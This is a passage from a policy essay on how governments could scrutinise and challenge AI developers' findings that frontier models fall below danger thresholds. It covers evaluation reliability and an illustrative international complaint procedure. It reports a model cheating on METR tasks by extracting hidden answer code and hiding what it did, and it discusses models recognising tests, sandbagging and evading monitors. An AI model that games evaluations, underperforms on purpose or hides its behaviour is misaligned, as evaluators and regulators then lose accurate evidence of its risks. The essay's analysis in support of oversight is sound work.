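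Whether the trial is reassuring depends on the threshold. It would be good evidence that 2025 models were below a threshold set at a tenfold increase in novices' success, but would leave the question open if the threshold were a doubling. The CB-1 threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and no trial result can be compared with that until somebody puts a number on "significantly".

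Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and AI users got at least a little further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also ran an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so it deserves less weight than a planned result would.

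The trial provides less evidence about today's models. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which are now several generations old, and GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh week. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

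The trial also involved beginners, so it is relevant to CB-1, which Anthropic already treats its models as having reached. It is barely relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing rare experts, so neither Anthropic nor a state disputing the CB-2 finding on Opus 5.5 could use it as evidence.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could count the cheating attempts in three ways, which gave very different results.

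| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure reflects the fact that the model didn't do the task, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that can find a hole in the test may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

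The model would have been below a 40-hour threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under either of the other two. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a reviewer would have to examine OpenAI's scores to check it, because METR's own measurement is inconclusive.

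METR had at least chosen its standard rule before it saw this model's results. A developer that decides how to treat a result after seeing it is harder to trust. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. Without safeguards, the model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic knew about the simulated people before the test started, and a reviewer would want to know whether it would have called a low score inconclusive for the same reason.

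### Findings that go out of date

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability partly with a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete an attack on a second network, modelled on industrial control systems.

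AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. AISI warned that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of a model, even when no new model comes out.

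With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on the second network makes a real improvement more plausible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes two versions called Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April, which Anthropic released to a limited group. A developer that tested the early version and released the later one could publish an accurate test result that understated the capabilities of the released version.

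A below-threshold finding can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. People learn to use the model better, and other companies release tools that work with it. AISI's estimates of hacking ability also assume a set amount of computing power, which gets cheaper. A reviewer would therefore ask whether the tests were sound when they were run and what has changed since.

Some findings, such as the CB-2 finding on Sonnet 5.5, depend on an earlier finding. In June, Anthropic (2026) likewise placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. A reviewer with limited time should start with the stronger model.

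### Abilities that the tests miss

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives a harmless example of how much it matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that test how well an AI system learns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the standard setup. The same model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played.

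OpenAI had a commercial reason to find those settings, because a high score impresses customers, but a developer testing for dangerous abilities has no such reason. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is.

Testers sometimes deliberately limit a model's performance. AISI caps the computing effort a model may spend on each short hacking task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. On the simulated networks, the cap was 40 times higher, but AISI still expected Mythos Preview to do better with more computing effort, which a criminal group or an intelligence service might be willing to pay for.

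Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. This matters for a threshold finding because a model could deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. But Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at carrying out hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

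METR was reassured that the bad behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to hide what it had done, was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model appeared to behave much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think tests shortly before release can settle whether such a model had improved or was hiding its behaviour. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

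Rost (2026) goes further in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, arguing that even full access to a model's files and training records doesn't solve the problem of models that notice they are being tested. This may be too pessimistic for a dispute about what a model can do. If outsiders can train the model a little further on relevant examples, they can often bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Methods that look inside a model have also helped detect sandbagging when the model's files are public. Nobody can yet show that these methods catch everything, so a reviewer should report how hard the testers tried instead of certifying that they found the model's limit.

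### What a reviewer would need

An outsider with only a system card can find gaps in its reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies places where Anthropic's verdict is more confident than its methods justify, though the essay doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. A government with a few good analysts could do a similar analysis, and this might be enough to justify opening a case.

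To test a below-threshold finding fully, a reviewer needs the exact version of the model that the developer tested, confirmation of how it differs from the one on sale, and the version without safeguards. The reviewer also needs the complete test logs, including abandoned runs, because the summary table in a system card can't show whether the model failed a task or refused it, whether it cheated, or whether the testing software crashed halfway.

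Last, the developer has to write down a decision rule before testing, stating which results would put the model above the threshold. In the trial with novices, for example, Hong and colleagues registered their design before the work started and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. After the study ended, but before they knew the groups, they reduced the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Because they disclosed both figures, a critic can judge whether the change mattered.

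A reviewer with deeper access to a model can answer more questions about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. At the first, evaluators can question the model, including a version without safeguards, and read its reasoning. At the second, they can also train it further on their own data and see the probability it gives to each possible next word. At the third, they can also examine its internal workings and the company's full test reports. The table adds what a reviewer can do from outside.

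| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The system card | Whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence | Whether the tests were sound, and what the company left out |
| The model on sale | What users can get despite the safeguards | What the model can do without them |
| First level of access | Whether the developer's main results can be repeated | Abilities that need better elicitation |
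| Second level | A better estimate of the most the model can do | Abilities hidden in ways that further training doesn't reveal |
| Third level | Whether the model shows signs of holding back, and whether the company reported its tests fairly | Whether the line was in the right place |

Test logs and the decision rule matter as much as the model. By repeating a test, a reviewer may learn that the first result was a fluke, but not that the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score. Charnock and colleagues leave the full transcripts of the developer's own tests to the third level, because they could contain dangerous details. A state that doubts whether the developer followed its procedure would find those transcripts more useful than access to the model's inner workings.

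A short review period limits what a reviewer can do at any level. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. External evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly reuse existing tests and find obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

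### What developers gave outside evaluators in 2026

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. This is roughly the first level of access. OpenAI also answered questions about its own risk assessment. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR understood that they would check only for secrets, and it did not change its conclusions. It still warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

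Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

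In mid-October, the evaluators best placed to question a CB-2 finding on biological weapons did not have the most freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biosecurity, was at the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. It was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

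Developers set these limits partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and how the company built it, and people who review several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Developers also have safety reasons, since a list of ways past the safeguards would help an attacker. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave both reasons for not publishing everything, and presented deep access for a few evaluators as the alternative. Supporting evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

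Charnock and colleagues think companies could already manage these risks at their second level of access, for example by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each evaluator can see and logging everything. Chemical inspectors negotiate similar managed access. Some trade secrets are harder to protect this way. A person familiar with the companies' dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider valuable property can bear directly on how risky a model is. A developer that withholds such information limits how well the reviewer can check its finding.

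The evaluators' independence is also in doubt because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture, will pay for its work, and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in an AI company should have no other significant business with it. The companies give evaluators access voluntarily, and a foreign government can't ask for a particular test to be run or repeated.

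### Disagreements that no test settles

Two governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model falls below a danger threshold. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how nuclear safety rules differ between countries. American rules require operators to keep the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. The French and American limits differ because the governments chose different amounts of risk, not because their engineers disagree about physics. Nuclear operators then have to prove that they comply, whereas frontier AI companies mostly choose the level themselves.

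Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving decisive help to someone who then causes a pandemic. A developer might accept that risk because of the model's benefits to medicine, or because a competitor would release something similar anyway. A laboratory in Nairobi that wants to use the model for vaccine research might agree with the developer. The government of Barbados might not, and more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would only make the estimate more precise.

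The usual 95 per cent confidence level is also a choice. After 60 failures, a reviewer who wants 99 per cent confidence has to allow for a success rate of up to about 7 per cent instead of 5. Researchers accept a one-in-twenty chance of error in most studies because somebody can correct the mistake later, which may not be possible after a pandemic. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much extra help for novices would be meaningful, so a trial cannot settle that. It also cannot settle what to do when the evidence is thin, which depends on who bears the burden of proof. The WTO's judges had to assign that burden before they could decide the hormones case.

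Rost draws on political theory to argue that people subject to a decision should be able to challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overridden. If this applies to AI findings, affected states have their strongest claim to a say on how much risk is acceptable, because that question requires no knowledge of virology. They could press that claim more easily if reviewers reported the range of success rates that the evidence allows separately from the threshold the developer chose. A state such as Kenya could then accept the range and object only to the threshold.

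## An objection procedure for AI threshold findings, step by step

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies with power over dangerous AI models. The proposals are much more detailed about who would write the rules than about how a government could object to a particular finding.

### What has been proposed

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization similar to the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. It would certify countries, not companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to adopt the organization's standards as law and show that its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of products containing AI from uncertified ones, and could withhold advanced chips from them. In the strictest version, a country that stopped enforcing these bans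 could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would be the default, whereas most treaties depend on someone volunteering to punish a violator.

A government that doubted a finding about one model could argue only that the host state's regulator was inadequate, a much larger accusation that one mistaken finding would hardly prove. The organisation would normally monitor a company only if the state with jurisdiction over it asked. Trager and colleagues recall a remark by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, that a lift inspected by the owner of the house wouldn't inspire the same confidence as one inspected by an outsider. Yet an affected state would have no right to call in an outside inspector.

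*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, comes closer to offering a complaint procedure. It proposes a scientific Commission that would estimate how risky each type of AI model is. That estimate would place the model in one of four tiers, ranging from no shared restrictions to a ban. An Adjudicator would hear disputes between member states and recommend remedies or penalties to a political Council, which would make the final decision, as the World Bank's Board did on the Cambodian loans. The paper leaves open whether a state could dispute the Commission's rating, what it would have to show, and whether the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

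*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, would allow the widest range of complainants. A table in its appendix calls for "efficient, impartial, and enforceable dispute channels" for governments, companies, researchers and the public. The entry names the WTO's system as a model, even though WTO appeals are paralysed. It gives no grounds for complaint or time limits.

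*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development. A country without an institute, such as Barbados, would presumably have to persuade another country's institute to act. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the one AI treaty that governments have concluded, offers less. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) notes that it provides for periodic consultations and the "friendly settlement of disputes". The draft by Scher and colleagues sets firm deadlines for complaints, but not for a complaint that a model has been misjudged.

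### Who could complain, and about what

The following procedure is an illustration that no government has proposed. It assumes that a group of states with large markets, perhaps the EU and some signatories of September's call, lets frontier developers sell there only if they accept reviews by a small standing body. The United States need not be a member. Any member can complain, so Barbados has the same right as Germany.

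The complaint is fictional too. Larkfield, a Californian developer, has a new model, Lark-4, which customers will use on Larkfield's computers. Larkfield finds that Lark-4 falls below the company's threshold for replacing rare experts in work on biological weapons, but the health ministry of Barbados doubts this finding.

Only member governments can file an objection, though scientists can send evidence to the body's staff. Opening the procedure to companies and the public, as the World Internet Conference suggests, would bring in more information but also many more weak cases. The staff can also open a case themselves, because a government may be too worried about American retaliation to file. The World Bank's directors similarly ordered the Qinghai investigation when the herders couldn't safely complain.

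A government can complain on any of three grounds, or combine them.

| Ground | What the state shows when it files | What the reviewers examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer broke its own rules | A commitment in the developer's policy, and a sign that the developer didn't keep it | Records of what the developer did | The policy may be too vague to break |
| The evidence doesn't support the finding | A gap in the published reasoning | Test logs, the tested model, and the reasoning from results to conclusion | The developer holds nearly all the evidence |
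| New facts have appeared | A credible result that the developer didn't have | Whether the old tests still support the finding | New results appear all the time |

A complaint about broken rules is the quickest to decide and needs the least science, but it is the least useful to Barbados because a developer can fully comply with a poor policy. A complaint about evidence challenges the basis of the finding but depends on access to the company's records. After the deadline for complaints, only new facts can reopen a finding. The WTO's 2008 hormones ruling offers a workable test for whether new facts are sufficient, which is that a qualified source must cast real doubt on the earlier evidence.

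These grounds don't cover a complaint that the danger threshold is in the wrong place, because three reviewers in a single case shouldn't decide how much risk the world accepts. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review, at fixed intervals, which models a binding agreement covers. A government could raise its objection in such a review. But the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so governments would still have to agree on the threshold themselves.

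### Publication and the request for reasons

A developer usually publishes its finding on the day it releases the model, too late for an objection to affect the release. European procurement law handles a similar problem by requiring a public authority that awards a large contract to wait, normally at least ten days, before signing it, so that losing bidders can object. If one does, the authority cannot sign at least until the review body has considered interim measures.

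Larkfield must publish its finding 14 days before it releases Lark-4. It must state how many attempts each result is based on, which version it tested, what result would have put the model above the threshold, and which earlier findings it relies on. It must also publish the model's cryptographic fingerprint. A company could evade the wait by selling "early access" to chosen customers and calling it testing, so the rule has to cover any use outside the company.

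The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed hands about every seven weeks, so the two-week wait would take up more than a quarter of the time a new leader can expect to stay ahead. If every developer waits, none falls behind the others, but a company that doesn't need the members' markets could skip the wait and gain two weeks on the rest.

Larkfield publishes a card that omits several of the required details. Barbados asks how many teams of experts tried to plan a weapon with the model's help, which version of the model they used, and what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. In this illustration, Larkfield has five days to answer, the limit that Scher and colleagues chose. The duty to answer falls on the developer because the American government may never have examined the finding.

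Larkfield replies that 12 teams tried and all failed, and that the teams used a version from five weeks before the final one. It says the answer to the third question is confidential. Every member gets the replies, so thirty governments needn't ask the same thing. Larkfield must also preserve all its test logs from the moment the request arrives. Because a company could answer with stock phrases, the reviewers count an evasive answer in the complaining state's favour when they decide whether to open a case.

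### Filing and screening

Barbados files its complaint on day 14, arguing that the evidence doesn't support the finding. The complaint can be short because it needs only a specific doubt and the public information behind it, but few small governments have staff who could write it. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law in Geneva has given developing countries legal help in trade disputes at reduced rates since 2001. A similar office could lend the ministry a virologist and a statistician. The office would need a budget and management separate from the reviewing body's, or that body would in effect be judging its own complaints.

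Three reviewers then decide, within seven days, whether the complaint deserves a review. It does if it raises a specific doubt that the published answers don't resolve. The arms-control treaties leave this decision to a vote of member governments, and the World Bank leaves it mostly to its Panel. A vote would suit this procedure badly, because governments would weigh their relations with Washington along with the complaint.

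A calculation with invented numbers shows why screening matters. Suppose that 2 per cent of below-threshold findings are wrong. Complaints follow half of the wrong findings and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 findings:

- 20 are wrong, and 10 of these draw a complaint.
- 980 are sound, and 49 of these draw a complaint.

Ten of the 59 complaints are justified, or about 17 per cent. Most complaints would be mistaken, even though governments are ten times as likely to complain about a wrong finding as about a sound one, because there are so many more sound findings. A complaint would still be informative, since it raises the chance that the finding is wrong from 2 per cent to about 17 per cent.

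Suppose the screening reviewers let through nine of the ten justified complaints and a fifth of the unjustified ones. About 19 cases remain, and 48 per cent of them are justified. The reviewers have rejected one justified complaint, so that wrong finding stands. Another ten wrong findings drew no complaint, and screening can't help with those. The body could also examine a few randomly chosen findings each year, as chemical inspectors make routine visits to declared plants.

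"Justified" here means that the finding is wrong. Reviewers would also uphold complaints where the developer broke its rules but reached the right answer, so the share of complaints upheld may be higher than these figures suggest.

Larkfield's competitors would like to see it delayed, and some have friendly governments. If those governments raised the share of sound findings that draw complaints from 5 per cent to 20, there would be 206 complaints per 1,000 findings, and only about 5 per cent of them would be justified. Even among the complaints that passed screening, fewer than one in five would be justified. Military rivals might also complain to learn what a model can do.

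Several rules would discourage abusive complaints. A complaining state would have to disclose who paid for its case and who helped prepare it. It would receive the reviewers' conclusions but no test records, so it would learn little of value. It might also have to pay the costs of an abusive complaint, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That penalty should apply only when a government knowingly relied on false information, because the same bill would deter Barbados much more than China, and poorer states should be able to use the right to complain as well as rich ones.

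A company could still find a small government willing to file a complaint for it, with no evidence linking the two. The screening reviewers could then judge the complaint only on its merits, and a competitor's complaint may well be correct.

Barbados's objection passes. Its best point is that the teams used an older version, as Larkfield has admitted. A claim that Lark-4 does well on biology quizzes would not have been enough. Scholefield and colleagues, citing the researcher Luca Righetti, note that a model that answers such questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon.

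### Whether to hold the release

The reviewers now have to choose an interim measure for the five weeks before they can rule. Filing could suspend the release automatically, but then anybody who can file a complaint can stop a product. A reviewer could also wait for proof of imminent harm, as the International Court of Justice does, and would then almost never act. Weighing the expected costs falls between these two. Holding the release pays when

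chance that the finding is wrong × harm if it is wrong × share of that harm that would arise or become irreversible during the review > cost of the delay.

Suppose that a wrong finding on Lark-4 would mean a 1 in 500 chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, an expected harm of $20 billion. Suppose too that a five-week delay would cost $500 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. These figures are invented.

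The remaining input is the share of harm that an adverse ruling cannot undo, which depends on how the developer distributes the model. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model after the ruling. The ruling cannot undo only the harm from the weeks of review, including anything a would-be attacker has already learned, and the table puts this share at 10 per cent. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, anyone can copy and run it. No ruling can bring the copies back, so the share is 100 per cent.

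| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided if the chance of error is 2% (no complaint) | $40 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss avoided at 17% (a complaint) | $340 million | $3.4 billion |
| Expected loss avoided at 48% (a complaint that passed screening) | $960 million | $9.6 billion |
| Chance of error above which a $500 million delay pays | 25% | 2.5% |

With these numbers, a complaint alone justifies holding back open weights, but it justifies holding back a hosted model only after screening. Without a complaint, neither delay is justified, so the formula doesn't support stopping every release.

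For a hosted model, a partial block is often better than a full hold. If blocking only the disputed biology functions cost $50 million and prevented 80 per cent of the harm during the review, it would be worth the money whenever the chance of error exceeded about 3 per cent. At 48 per cent, it would avoid an expected $768 million in harm. A full hold would avoid $192 million more but cost an extra $450 million. The reviewers therefore let Larkfield release Lark-4 on day 21 with its strictest biology safeguards and without the exemptions it usually gives to approved researchers. Some of those researchers work on vaccines, so the restriction harms health as well as costing money.

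This option is barely available for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. A state also has to file a complaint about an open model before the developer publishes it, because after that an interim measure can do little except stop the developer from helping people use it.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of harm, which is the input people know least about. If the expected harm were $2 billion instead of $20 billion, a full hold on the hosted model would never be worthwhile, even if the finding were certainly wrong. A hold on open weights would be worthwhile if the chance that the finding was wrong were above 25 per cent. Holding back a model also prevents almost no harm if an equally capable open one is already on the internet. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise regulators to use the most conservative estimate in a reasonable range when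 science can't settle the risk. That is sensible for a short and narrow restriction, but applying it to every model would stop most of them.

The findings would turn out to be sound for more than half of the models that the reviewers restricted. Courts that grant an injunction often require the plaintiff to post money to cover the defendant's losses, but Barbados couldn't cover $500 million. The members could share the cost through a fund, or leave it with developers as part of the price of selling in the members' markets. Developers would object to bearing it, and the objection is fair when the complaint turns out to be groundless.

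### Access to the evidence

WTO governments exchange their evidence directly, which would be reckless here. Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries may use an international body to discover technological secrets, as some people believe happened at the IAEA. They would therefore have the host state's own regulator inspect companies. That protects secrets, but it lets the host state control access to the evidence in a dispute about its own company. In Larkfield's case, it might also mean that no outsider saw the evidence.

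In the illustration, only the four specialist reviewers get managed access, at Larkfield's offices, to the test logs, the transcripts and the version of Lark-4 without safeguards. Barbados may send a scientist to watch them rerun the harmless parts of the tests. The Fukushima water example suggests that a government finds a result easier to accept when its own expert was present.

A leak is still possible, and if the transcripts concern biological weapons, it could do more damage than a wrong finding. For the most dangerous transcripts, two of the four specialists could read the text and give the others a graded summary. A developer would have to trust a few named people, as Anthropic already trusts METR's staff. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas Larkfield could object to a reviewer only over a conflict of interest.

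Independent experts are in short supply, but the procedure would need little of their time. If developers made 50 findings a year, the invented rates above would lead to about three complaints. Even if all three passed screening, four specialists working for six weeks on each would do 72 weeks of work a year, less than two full-time jobs. The difficulty is finding people with the expertise, clearance to handle dangerous material and no conflict of interest. The body could keep a list of perhaps thirty and pay them a retainer.

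### The review and the ruling

The reviewers ask whether the records support Larkfield's conclusion, not whether they would have reached it themselves, much as the WTO's judges did in the Australia apples case. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should prove what. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do so. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted proposals for AI treaties, think developers should provide affirmative evidence of safety. The illustration divides the burden of proof. Barbados had to give a specific reason for doubt, and Larkfield then had to justify its finding.

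The logs show that three of the 12 teams lost access to the model halfway through because of a software fault and that Larkfield counted them as failures, which Barbados couldn't have known. This makes only a modest difference, because nine complete attempts without a success are consistent with a true success rate as high as 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for 12 attempts. The larger problem is that the final version scored clearly higher than the older one when the reviewers repeated the automated tests, and Larkfield had written down no reason for assuming that the teams' results would carry over to the final version.

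The reviewers can make one of three rulings: the evidence supports the finding, it doesn't, or the developer withheld too much for them to tell. The third has the same consequences as the second. The reviewers never certify that a model is safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has cautioned that evaluations can't currently certify safety.

On day 56 the reviewers rule that the evidence doesn't support Larkfield's finding. They could publish this and leave the consequences to governments, as an Espoo inquiry does, or order the company to withdraw the model, much as the International Court ordered Japan to revoke its whaling permits. But publication alone might change nothing, and withdrawal would treat Lark-4 as dangerous when nobody has shown that it is. The reviewers instead require Larkfield to apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold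 until it has repeated the team test on the final version.

Because Larkfield could respond by rewriting its threshold, the ruling applies the policy in force when the company published its finding. The ruling also covers Lark-4 Mini, a cheaper model that Larkfield released in the meantime and declared below the threshold on the basis of its Lark-4 finding. If the ruling covered only Lark-4, it would concern a model that customers were already abandoning for its successor.

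Two of the reviewers stay on to check Larkfield's retest, whereas the World Bank's management monitors its own follow-up. Larkfield has 28 days to run the retest. It recruits 20 teams and records in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. All 20 fail, and none comes close. The reviewers accept the new finding and lift the restrictions. Barbados was right that the evidence was weak, and Lark-4 was probably below the threshold all along.

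### The timetable

| Day | Step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield publishes its finding | The company leaves out what matters |
| 5 | Last day to ask for reasons | A small ministry hasn't read the card yet |
| 10 | Larkfield answers | Stock phrases |
| 14 | Barbados files | Fear of retaliation |
| 21 | Screening and interim measure; release | A justified complaint fails, or a sound model is held up |
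| 21 to 49 | Access to evidence and review | Too little time for new tests |
| 56 | Ruling | The model already has a successor |
| 84 | Retest complete | The company rewrites its threshold |

Barbados gets a ruling six weeks after it files, far sooner than it would from the World Bank's Panel or an Espoo inquiry. International judges can work this fast when the question is narrow. In November 1997 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order Guinea to release the tanker Saiga. The judges ruled in its favour three weeks later, but Guinea held the ship until the end of February.

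Six weeks is still barely fast enough. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so another company will probably have overtaken Lark-4 around the time of the ruling. The four weeks for evidence leave the reviewers little time to invent better tests than Larkfield's. Giving them three months would produce better evidence, but the model would be older by the time they ruled. Some developers might prefer that. A possible compromise is to rule on the existing evidence in six weeks and let the reviewers continue if the same doubt affects the company's next model.

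### When the developer or the host state refuses

If Larkfield ignored the ruling, the members would restrict sales of Lark-4. A restriction by Barbados alone wouldn't worry the company, so the agreement has to oblige all the members to act together. The nearest precedent is in aviation. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a foreign country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed. In both cases a government used a power it already had over its own territory instead of relying on someone else's assurance of safety. A ban on an AI model gives less protection than a ban on flights, because the harm can still come from elsewhere.

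The United States might, on national security grounds, forbid Larkfield to hand over its records. The reviewers would then treat the finding as unsupported, and the company would lose sales because of its own government's decision. Larkfield might lobby Washington to relent, or Washington might put tariffs on the countries that complained. Filing jointly spreads the risk of tariffs, and so does letting the body's staff open cases. The agreement could also bar a developer from cutting off a country for complaining, although that wouldn't help against an American order like the one in June.

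Larger states have other ways to put pressure on developers. Frontier companies need sites and electricity for data centres, and some look for them abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre near Narvik in Norway, whose prime minister helped launch September's call. Barbados has no comparable site to offer, but a government in Norway's position could make permits or power contracts conditional on accepting reviews. It would have to do so before construction, when the company could still move to a neighbouring country that might offer easier terms. Once the site was built, the company would have more to lose, but a government that added conditions then would risk lawsuits and its reputation with other investors.

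Any party can use publicity. One article about Qinghai did more to reopen that decision than the Bank's own consultant did from inside. A published ruling that Larkfield counted three broken tests as failures would interest hospital customers, insurers and competitors. It would embarrass a careful company far more than a careless one, and the effect would wear off if such rulings became common.

Developers and host states would accept the procedure more readily if they gained something from it. Larkfield might prefer one review accepted by every member to twenty national ones. For governments without AI companies, Stauffacher thinks access to the technology is decisive. He reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance, and argues that they won't support binding rules that seem to protect those who already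 have the technology. He would therefore pair limits on extreme risks with funded access to computing power and open models, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of those states feel the promise was poorly kept. A government that relies on Larkfield's model in its clinics, with no alternative, will also hesitate to file a complaint against it.
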